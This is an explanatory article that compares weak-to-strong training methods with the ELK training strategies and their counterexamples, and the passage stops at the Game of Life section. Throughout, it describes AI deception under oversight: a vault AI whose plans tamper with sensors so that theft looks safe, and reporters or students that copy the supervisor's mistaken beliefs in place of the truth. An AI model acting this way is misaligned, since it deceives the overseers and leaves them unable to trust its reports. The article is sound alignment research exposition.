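# Weak-to-strong training methods and the strategies proposed for eliciting latent knowledge

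## The two problems and how a method is matched to a strategy

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed it in December 2021. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI described weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable language model trained on the flawed answers of a smaller model often becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Developers have steered language models largely by having people judge the outputs, and both lines of work start from the worry that this stops working once the outputs are too complicated for people to assess.

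ARC's researchers proposed training strategies and then looked for hypothetical situations in which they would fail, while OpenAI's researchers ran experiments and measured accuracy. Several methods tried in weak-to-strong experiments resemble strategies that ARC had already examined and found inadequate. The situation that defeats a strategy in theory might also help predict where the similar method will fail in a real training run. Checking this requires some detail about both setups and a fixed way of comparing them.

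### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI works them instead. The central part of the AI is the *predictor*, which takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to predict those judgements, and a search over many action sequences picks one whose predicted video people are likely to judge good.

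The search selects for videos that look good, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, looks as reassuring as a plan that stops the thief. People cannot tell these plans apart by reading the actions, because many useful plans are far too complicated to follow. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to depend on it, partly because a clever enough plan may defeat all the cameras at once, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system is already in a bad position.

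Yet the predictor has, in some sense, worked out that the tampering will happen, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room. This is the latent knowledge of the title. To get at it, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter would be enough, because the owner could reject every plan for which the answer is no without learning how the tampering was supposed to work.

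### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI runs the vault, so any attempt at tampering is clumsy and visible, and people label what happened. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too subtle for people to follow.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a graph whose nodes are variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on some wire. Arrows mark which variables depend on which, and attached probabilities let one compute how likely the values of the unobserved nodes are, given the observed ones. They assume the human labellers reason with a Bayes net too, but one with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what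 is there, while the human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

A *direct translator* is a reporter that computes the human's nodes from the predictor's nodes, so it answers according to what the predictor represents as true. In the example, it would search the points in space for the diamond and look up which of the human's options that location falls under. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs them through a copy of the human's reasoning, and gives the answer a human who had seen that video would give.

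Let x be a situation (the opening video, the actions, and the video that follows), T(x) the direct translator's answer, and H(x) the human's answer. The training labels are H(x), and they cover only a set E of easy situations in which the human gets the answer right. As long as the predictor is also right about those situations, T(x) = H(x) for every x in E, so any training loss that compares answers with labels over E is the same for a reporter that answers T(x) and one that answers H(x). Outside E, the two answers can differ. If someone has tampered with the camera too subtly for a person to notice, H(x) is "the diamond is there" and T(x) is "it is gone". No label covers that case because nobody could supply a correct one.

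Both fit the data equally well, so which one training produces depends on *inductive bias*, the learning procedure's tendency to settle on some functions over others that fit the same data. (Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, since only it reproduces them, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set that possibility aside.) A human simulator is no use to the owner, because it would give the same wrong answers as a person fooled by the video, and the search would go on rewarding plans that fool people.

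### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the predictor works internally and how the humans arrive at their answers. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can still argue that the case is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter after all. If that argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. A *counterexample* here is a possible situation in which a training strategy would select a bad reporter.

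The breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and knows better. For example, the model might correctly predict every visible consequence of a theft while denying that the theft took place. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "knowing", but they argue that the strategies examined so far fail in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knows the truth.

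In a second round of the game, the strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the labels herself, because she knows things the watchers do not. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan on number 9. A watcher thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the watcher will get this example wrong, while a direct translator will tend to get it right, so the strategy defeats the original human simulator.

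The breaker responds with a better simulator, one that does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net, as a person would if they had the patience to check for all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter gets the operator's example right. It errs only where the predictor itself missed the trick, and there the direct translator errs too, so no training example distinguishes the two reporters any longer. The AI then finds an attack that relies on physics missing from the human's net, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent, and the better simulator reports that all is well.

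The game continues with other ways of collecting better data, and then with *regularisers*, penalties added to the training loss to steer the choice among functions that fit the data equally well. No strategy survives in the worst case, though some do better than others. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He and his co-authors insisted on the worst case because they feared that a method good enough for human-level systems might fail with little warning soon after systems passed that level, and because they found they could rule out a dozen ideas on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They also expected the failures to be useful to people running experiments, because knowing where a strategy could fail helps an experimenter decide what to measure. That expectation justifies comparing these strategies with weak-to-strong training.

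### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study people supervising models more capable than themselves, at a time when no such models were available. They put a small model in the place of the person. For any task with known correct answers, the experiment goes like this:

1. Take a small pretrained language model (one that has so far learned only to predict text) and fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further, on correct answers to the task. This is the *weak supervisor*. Have it label a fresh set of examples.
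2. Take a much larger pretrained model and fine-tune it on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes and all. This is the *strong student*.
3. Take the same large model and fine-tune it on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, a stand-in for everything the large model knows about the task.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, but their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Phrases such as "a GPT-2-level supervisor" describe a model's level within this family, not the published GPT-2.

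Burns and colleagues used three families of tasks. The largest consists of 22 public language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense, science questions and sentiment. They turned each dataset into a yes-or-no problem with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores about 50%. They then split each dataset in half, trained the weak supervisor on one half, and had it label the other half with probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

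Chess puzzles are another family of tasks. The input is the list of moves leading to a position, and the model has to produce the best next move. The weak supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled 50,000 more for the student. Pretraining had included games between fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher), so the large models had already learned a good deal of chess, though the moves in those games were not always the best ones.

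The remaining family, reward modelling, is closest to the problem the experiment is meant to represent. Companies train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with the reward model. Burns and colleagues took comparison data that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Their model scores each of two replies, and a standard S-shaped function turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people would prefer the second. They measured how often the model predicted the preference correctly and did not run the reinforcement learning that would normally follow.

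To compare results across such different tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor accuracy)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

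Because the PGR is a ratio, it can mislead when the gaps being compared differ in size. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer models. The student built on the smaller model reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The student built on the larger model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The larger student was more accurate despite its lower PGR.

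A single PGR also doesn't identify which mistakes the student makes, which matters more for a comparison with ELK. In the example of 60, 75 and 90, applied to 100 yes-or-no questions, the student might be right on all 60 questions the supervisor got right and on 15 of the 40 it got wrong. All 25 of the student's errors would then be copies of the supervisor's, and the two would agree on 85 questions. Or the student might be right on all 40 questions the supervisor got wrong and make 25 errors of its own elsewhere, so that the two would agree on only 35. The PGR is 50% in both cases. For this reason, Burns and colleagues also measured *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer, and looked at it separately on the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

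The experiment needs correct labels to compute a ceiling, so it works only on tasks where people can already check the answers, while ELK concerns tasks where nobody can. Burns and colleagues accept this limit so that they have something to measure. To avoid tuning their methods to the correct answers, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until they had settled on the methods.

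### What Burns and colleagues say about ELK

Burns and colleagues cite the ELK work in several places and present their setup as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". They describe how a student might go wrong by learning to predict how the weak supervisor would have classified each example, and they connect this with the human simulator by name. In an appendix footnote, they treat imitating the weak model and learning the human simulator as two descriptions of the same thing. They therefore draw one central correspondence themselves, in which the weak-to-strong counterpart of the human simulator is the *supervisor imitator*, a student that reproduces the weak supervisor's answers, including its errors.

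Burns and colleagues also stress two differences between their experiments and humans supervising superhuman models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, since they learn from so much human writing, so they should find it easy to imitate a human supervisor. GPT-4 had no comparable reason to learn what mistakes a much smaller language model makes. In their terms, human judgement may be *salient* to a future model, meaning that the model already represents it strongly enough to pick it up from little supervision, while the weak supervisor's judgement may not be salient to GPT-4. The experiments could therefore understate the danger of imitation. Second, GPT-4's pretraining text contained many of the answers, or similar ones, written by competent people. What a superhuman model knows might never have appeared in any text, and might be harder to elicit.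 The image experiment slightly eases this concern, because the newer image models had learned from pictures without any labels and their students still outperformed AlexNet.

Burns and colleagues do not pair each of their training methods with an ARC strategy. They list some properties a good student should have, such as disagreeing with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong and giving consistent answers. These resemble some of ARC's ideas, but Burns and colleagues do not make that connection in the list. Pairing a particular method with a particular strategy is therefore an interpretation, unless an author has made the pairing, and it is less certain than the link between the supervisor imitator and the human simulator.

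Matching the parts of weak-to-strong training to those of ELK takes some interpretation. Most naturally, the large pretrained model corresponds to the predictor (though it predicts text, while the SmartVault's predictor predicts video), the fine-tuned classifier to the reporter, and the weak supervisor to the human labeller. The match is imperfect. An ELK reporter reads the internal state of a predictor that must keep predicting about as well as before, whereas weak-to-strong training usually adjusts all the large model's weights, and it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at predicting text. ARC mostly reasons about labels without errors, but a weak supervisor's labels contain many. ARC also wants a method that works in every case, while Burns and colleagues report typical results, often a median over 22 datasets.

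### Matching a method to a strategy

With those differences in view, a weak-to-strong method and an ELK strategy can be compared in a fixed order.

1. State the method as an algorithm: which model trains, on which labels, with which loss, and when training stops. A label such as "regularisation" covers too many different things to compare.
2. Name the ELK strategy nearest to it, and say whether an author drew the connection or whether it is an interpretation.
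3. Say where the two differ. A method may share an intuition with a strategy and still act on a different part of the system.
4. State the *condition* of the counterexample, that is, what must hold in a given setting for the counterexample to apply there.
5. Say what the failure would look like in an experiment. Low accuracy alone is weak evidence, since there are many ways to be inaccurate. High agreement with the supervisor on the very questions the supervisor gets wrong is much closer to the mark.
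6. Compare this with the results that exist.

A made-up method illustrates the steps. Each chess puzzle in the dataset comes with a full solution several moves long, but the models have to give only the first move. Suppose an experimenter shows the later moves to the weak supervisor while it labels, and hides them from the student. The closest ELK strategy is the one in which the vault's operator supplies the labels, because in both cases the labeler knows more than an ordinary observer of the same input. But the operator made the plan herself, while the supervisor has only received a hint and will still make mistakes.

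The counterexample becomes a student that learns to answer as the weak supervisor would *with* the hint. It requires that the student can work out what the hinted supervisor would say, and that some test puzzles are too hard for the supervisor even with the hint. In the data, this student would do well on the puzzles where the hint is enough and repeat the supervisor's mistakes on the rest, although the ceiling model solves many of those. The sixth step has to wait until somebody runs the experiment.

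Under ARC's rules, a strategy must work in every consistent and physically possible situation, however unlikely, so the breaker wins by describing one in which it fails. Such a counterexample shows that training could select a bad reporter in some case. It does not apply to a case chosen for other reasons, such as GPT-4 learning to mark science questions, until someone checks that its condition holds there. Even then, it may show only that failure is possible. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove both a stronger and a weaker result in a formal model of ELK, where an "evaluation simulator" takes the place of the human simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to anticipate, then every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes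 no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may produce the simulator. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and real training procedures are seldom indifferent.

The comparison in the sixth step is informative when the condition holds. If the student then fails with the expected pattern of errors, there is some reason to trust the counterexample as a guide to experiments. If the student succeeds, the counterexample remains possible, but the learning procedure probably had a preference for the better answer that the argument on paper left out. When the condition is absent, a failure must have some other cause, and ARC should not be credited with foreseeing it. A success without the condition is the easiest result to misread. Both the optimist and the breaker would expect it, so a high PGR on a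 task where imitating the supervisor was never easy is little evidence about tasks where it is easy.

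## Plain fine-tuning on weak labels and the baseline of generalising from easy questions

The simplest weak-to-strong method, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning, trains the student on the weak supervisor's labels as if they were correct. For the language tasks, they replaced the student's last layer, which normally chooses the next word, with one that has two outputs, yes and no. They then trained the whole model for two passes over the data to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the model puts high probability on the label. They trained the chess students for five passes and the reward models for one.

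The ELK strategy closest to plain fine-tuning on weak labels is the baseline, which trains the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently. This comparison is an interpretation, though Burns and colleagues come close to it when they warn that the human simulator is a particular danger for their naive method. In both cases the trainer takes the labels at face value and relies on the model's existing knowledge to go beyond what the labeller knows. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation to make its predictions, so translating that understanding into words might be the most natural way to answer.

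The main difference is that ELK's baseline leaves out every situation in which people might be mistaken, whereas a weak supervisor labels everything, including the questions it gets wrong.

### Why systematic errors favour the imitator

Christiano and colleagues argue in an appendix that a preference for honest reporters during training can decide between an honest reporter and a human simulator only if the two reach about the same loss. This requires labels without systematic errors, meaning mistakes with a pattern that a model can learn. If the labels contain such errors, the human simulator copies the pattern and reaches a lower loss. Friedl and colleagues prove a related theorem about evaluators whose mistakes a model can anticipate.

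With a built-in preference for honesty, training can tolerate a few mistakes in the data, and Christiano and colleagues call the tolerable amount the margin of error. If training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 does no harm, since the dataset will probably contain no errors. If it takes a billion examples, the rate has to be around one in a billion.

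The ELK report suggests that people could get the rate of labelling errors as low as one in 10,000. The loss could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. A second AI could point out how the person might be mistaken, so that the person declines to judge doubtful cases. Researchers could also look for the few examples that push the reporter towards simulation, and relabel or discard them. For these reasons the report treats bad data as a lesser obstacle than inductive bias, although it notes that other writers have seen bad data as the core problem. Naive fine-tuning uses none of these remedies, and weak supervisors are wrong far more often than one time in 10,000. Some of the weak labels that Burns and colleagues used were only about 60% accurate.

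An invented example shows how much the pattern of the errors matters. A weak supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no science questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A truthful student knows every correct answer, so it agrees with 80% of the labels. If it must use the same confidence on every question, it does best by putting 80% on the correct answer, which gives an average cross-entropy of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50 per question. An imitator instead tries to predict the supervisor's label.

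If the mistakes are random, the imitator cannot tell where the next one will be, so it does best by predicting the correct answer with 80% confidence, exactly as the truthful student does. It could lower its training loss by memorising the 200 mistakes, but that would not help it predict the label of a new question. If the supervisor instead goes wrong on every question that contains the word "not", an imitator that notices this can predict every label.

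| Loss per question at 20% label error | Truthful student | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes fall at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistakes fall on every question containing "not" | 0.50 | about 0 |

The truthful student could lower its loss by giving each answer a 50% probability on the questions with "not". Even then, its loss could not fall below 0.2 × ln 2, about 0.14, unless it started to favour wrong answers.

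The student may still begin with a preference for the truth, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, compares to a prior in Bayesian statistics. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the truth has the higher prior. Suppose this initial advantage is worth 100 units of total loss and the supervisor's errors are fully predictable. At a 20% error rate, a student that imitates the supervisor has a loss 0.50 lower per question than a truthful student, so it overtakes the truthful student after about 200 questions. At a 1% error rate this takes about 1,800 questions, and at 1 in 10,000 it takes about 98,000. Gradient descent doesn't keep a running total like this, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

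Students should therefore copy more of their supervisors' mistakes when they train for longer, see more labels, or can predict the mistakes more easily. Burns and colleagues likewise expect naive training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Random mistakes are the exception, because additional labels let the student average them out.

### How much the students copied

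In nearly every combination of task, supervisor and student that Burns and colleagues tried, the naively trained student beat its supervisor, but the PGR depended heavily on the task. On the language datasets it was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than the supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On reward modelling, it was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

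Finding out whether copying accounts for the shortfall requires measuring how often student and supervisor agree. A student that repeats none of its supervisor's mistakes can agree with it only on questions the supervisor gets right, so their agreement can't exceed the supervisor's accuracy. Any agreement above that limit must come from shared mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student is repeating its mistakes on at least 10% of all questions, a third of those the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than supervisor accuracy, across all three families of tasks and all model sizes. Naively trained students therefore copy some errors, as the ELK argument predicts.

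The effect of student size is harder to square with that argument. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, and on the language tasks agreement fell most on the questions the supervisor got wrong. One might have expected the reverse, because a larger model has more capacity to learn the supervisor's pattern of mistakes and training rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier work on knowledge distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's outputs, which found this surprisingly difficult even for models with enough capacity. In the example, GPT-4 may be able to represent the rule behind a small model's mistakes but need far more labels than it gets to discover it.

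Lower agreement does not always bring higher accuracy. On chess, agreement also fell as students got larger, but the PGR got worse. A student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor on a yes-or-no question must be right, but on a chess puzzle it can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. This suggests weak labels can damage a student's play in ways other than passing on mistakes, though the published measurements do not separate these effects.

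Reward modelling is also a choice between two options, so the chess explanation does not apply. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then lost accuracy within a single pass over the data, which fits the prediction that longer training means more copying. Yet larger students agreed less with their supervisors on this task too. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question. People's preference between two replies may be less salient to a pretrained model than the correctness of a science answer. The student would then have a smaller head start and do badly even if the supervisor's errors were no easier to copy.

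### Making the errors easier to predict

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which Burns and colleagues held the error rate fixed and changed the structure of the errors, because error patterns vary along with everything else from one task to another. In the first experiment, they ran a mid-sized model on SciQ, a science question set, and saved its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. Each supervisor was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, that could use only the first k numbers in the list. The student was a probe that could use the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled 13,000 more.

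In this setup the students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then trained students on correct labels with a random subset flipped, so that the labels were as accurate as the supervisors' had been. These students were far more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The students were roughly as accurate as the original supervisor, which means that they filtered out the random noise and kept the systematic errors. The invented example gives the same result.

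A second experiment used the ordinary language datasets with artificial labels. Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels until their accuracy matched a weak model's. They flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on the questions the strong ceiling model was least sure of, or on those it was most confidently right about. The PGR varied widely even though label accuracy was the same. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's labels, students often improved for a while and then began to learn its mistakes. These results fit all the predictions except the one about the amount of data, which the experiment did not isolate.

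In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question stating whether the weak supervisor considered the answer correct, so the student could copy the supervisor by reading that sentence. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks. This is the clearest case in which the condition of the ELK counterexample holds, and the student fails in the way the counterexample predicts. The case is artificial, since real labellers do not write their labels into the input. Burns and colleagues also made copying harder by adding random noise to ordinary weak labels. Students then followed the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

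Theory gives a more exact account of which errors the student learns. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn linearly, so that training on a mixture of labels gives the same mixture of the students that each set of labels would have produced. Let f be the true answers, e the supervisor's errors, and g = f + e the supervisor's answers. In the simplest case, the student keeps the part of g that its features can express and drops the rest, which is an orthogonal projection, P. If the features can express f completely, the student ends up with Pg = f + Pe.

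The student's mean squared error is then ‖Pe‖², compared with ‖e‖² for the supervisor. Because the kept and dropped parts of the error are at right angles, the student improves by ‖e − Pe‖², the squared size of the part it could not express. Li and Cai credit this identity to earlier work by Charikar and colleagues. In one of their examples, weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where the larger component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can express, and 6 in the other. The student can do worse than the supervisors because it may also be unable to express part of the truth.

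Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, and the formula does not obviously explain why larger students copy fewer errors, since a larger model should be able to express more of them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) makes a related criticism, that theories of this kind often assume the student can represent the truth and do not explain why a larger student is usually needed for any gain. The role of training time is also less settled than the simple prediction suggests. Earlier theories credit the student's gain to greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes a mechanism that needs none of these. In its first setting, student and teacher solve the same kind of linear regression without regularisation, and the student trains to convergence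 on fresh examples labelled by the teacher. If that mechanism carries over to language models, a student could train to convergence without inheriting all of its teacher's errors.

### Correct labels on easy questions

Burns and colleagues also trained students on correct labels for easy examples and tested them on harder ones. These experiments match ELK's baseline more closely than naive fine-tuning does, since the labels contain no mistakes. For chess, they used difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve the puzzles. They trained the models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300 across runs, and tested them on sets that included puzzles rated above 2000.

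Training on easy puzzles improved the models on average, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range. On the hardest puzzles, the fine-tuned models did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

The chess result is weak evidence about the human simulator counterexample, which requires a model that knows how the labeller would judge a hard case. The chess models probably lacked that knowledge. Solutions to easy puzzles do not show how a weak player would go wrong on a hard one, and the pretraining data excluded games by players rated below 1800. The models therefore had little opportunity to learn beginners' mistakes, and little in their training would have led them to apply them.

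The language datasets have no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that got it right, provided that all larger models did too. They trained every student on the same number of correctly labelled examples and varied only the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose when they allowed harder examples, so training on easy questions alone leaves room for improvement even with perfect labels. Large models still did well after training only on easy examples. In another version, GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, and students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalised very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, and the extra context may make some of them easier for a small model.

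These results may also explain why another attempt to imitate the ELK baseline gave little benefit. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the weak supervisor was most confident. The supervisor was usually more accurate when it was more confident, so this should have produced a smaller, more accurate set, much like the questions that people can answer confidently. It helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate. By then, the information lost with the harder examples may have outweighed the benefit of removing the mistakes.

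### Replications on open models

EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to supervise one with eight billion, Llama 3 8B. It reran the 22 language datasets with some additions, for 25 in all. It calculated the PGR from the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The PGR was above zero on 21 datasets. On the other four, all the models scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to measure.

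EleutherAI did not get that result with entirely plain fine-tuning. Its default loss included a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, and the team stopped training when the student's score on held-out weak labels was best. The team used plain cross-entropy only in a comparison of losses, in which none of the alternatives was convincingly better. The positive results probably do not depend on the extra term, but they are less direct evidence about the naive method than those of Burns and colleagues.

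EleutherAI also tried several other changes to the training, mostly without success, and suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already be close to eliciting everything the strong model knows about these tasks. A later Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, gives some reason to doubt this. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising one of four billion parameters. Teams of Claude agents then raised the PGR to 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours of research. The models and the task differed from EleutherAI's, so this does not refute the suggestion, but a method's failure to beat plain training does not mean that no more of the student's knowledge can be elicited.

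Plain fine-tuning has done worse when the test data differ from the training data, a setup somewhat closer to the unfamiliar situations at issue in ELK. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this on text classification. When Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, the student reached 68.60% accuracy, compared with 68.17% for the supervisor and 72.15% for the ceiling, a PGR of about 11%. When Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised Qwen2.5-7B, the PGR was about 30%. The supervisor and ceiling were only about four points apart in each case, so a difference of a fraction of a point in accuracy changes the PGR a lot. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trained students on weak labels for easy questions and tested them on hard ones. It reported that the students were still far from the strong model's full ability, even with its improvements over the plain baseline.

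Similarity between the supervisor and the student may matter as well as accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined whether the supervisor's similarity to the untrained student could predict the student's improvement, using 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the language tasks. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other. That fits the idea that a student most readily copies mistakes it is already inclined to make. But the students were trained with a version of the confidence loss, so the results don't measure plain fine-tuning directly.

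EleutherAI says that even when a student generalises in the right direction, somebody has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Li and Cai prove a version of this for linear learners. They construct two possible worlds that have the same inputs, supervisors' answers and students, and differ only in which answers are true. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an average squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without correct labels, no procedure can distinguish the worlds, however many unlabelled examples it uses. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish them, provided that the labels give information about the truth that the supervisors' answers don't. The easy cases in ELK's baseline don't give this information, since both reporters answer them alike.

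## Early stopping and small updates as a preference for simple reporters

Plain fine-tuning lets the labels move the student's weights any distance from their pretrained values. Several common techniques limit that movement. Early stopping ends training before the loss has finished falling. A weight penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, or with their distance from their starting values. A low-rank update lets each weight matrix change only by the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The strictest technique freezes the pretrained network and trains a small classifier on its activations.

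The closest ELK strategy is to penalise the complexity of the reporter. Christiano and colleagues name early stopping and weight decay, the usual form of weight penalty, as ways of doing this, so they made that part of the match themselves. Extending it to low-rank updates and to students trained on weak labels is an interpretation. In their pseudocode, the trainer minimises

question-answering loss + λ × (sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters)

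where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They doubt that a sum of squares is the most realistic measure of complexity, but they leave the details open because they think one counterexample defeats essentially every version.

The penalty can be weaker in ELK than in weak-to-strong training. In ELK the two reporters have the same question-answering loss, so any positive λ makes training favour the simpler one. With weak labels, the penalty has to outweigh the imitator's lower loss. In the earlier invented example, where the supervisor went wrong on every question containing "not", the imitator's average loss was 0.50 lower than the truthful student's. With λ at 0.1, the imitator would have to be more than 5 units more complex before training favoured the truthful student. Raising λ lowers that threshold, but too strong a penalty stops the student from learning the task.

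ELK's penalty counts only the reporter's parameters, not the predictor's. A weak-to-strong student is a single network, so the closest equivalent is a penalty on how far its weights move from their pretrained values, which roughly measures how much training has to add to what the model already contains. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights towards zero, so it can also erode what the model learned in pretraining.

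### Why the honest reporter might be simpler

A human simulator has to contain every concept in the human's model, how those concepts depend on one another, and a procedure for working out what a person would conclude from a video. A direct translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each concept. To answer a question about the diamond, it needs a rule for finding diamonds among the predictor's variables. It does not need a model of how people think diamonds, thieves and cameras affect each other, because the predictor has already computed what happened.

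The difference is larger if the reporter answers only one kind of question. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for questions about which places contain diamonds, for example, or even for a single question. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model, because a person's belief about the diamond depends on their beliefs about everything else in the scene. A single trustworthy narrow reporter could also help train a general one, which would have to agree with it. Weak-to-strong experiments on the language datasets already use this narrow form, because each student learns to answer one type of yes-or-no question.

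The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator can keep getting larger. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that must say how many people are in a room, using a predictor that reasons in terms of low-level physics. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translation is fairly short. Each step further from human concepts, to molecules, then atoms, then fields, may lengthen it. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter. They concede that this example is not very realistic and that physics does not have endless layers, but they think it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing neural networks.

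### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the argument precise by setting it in the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

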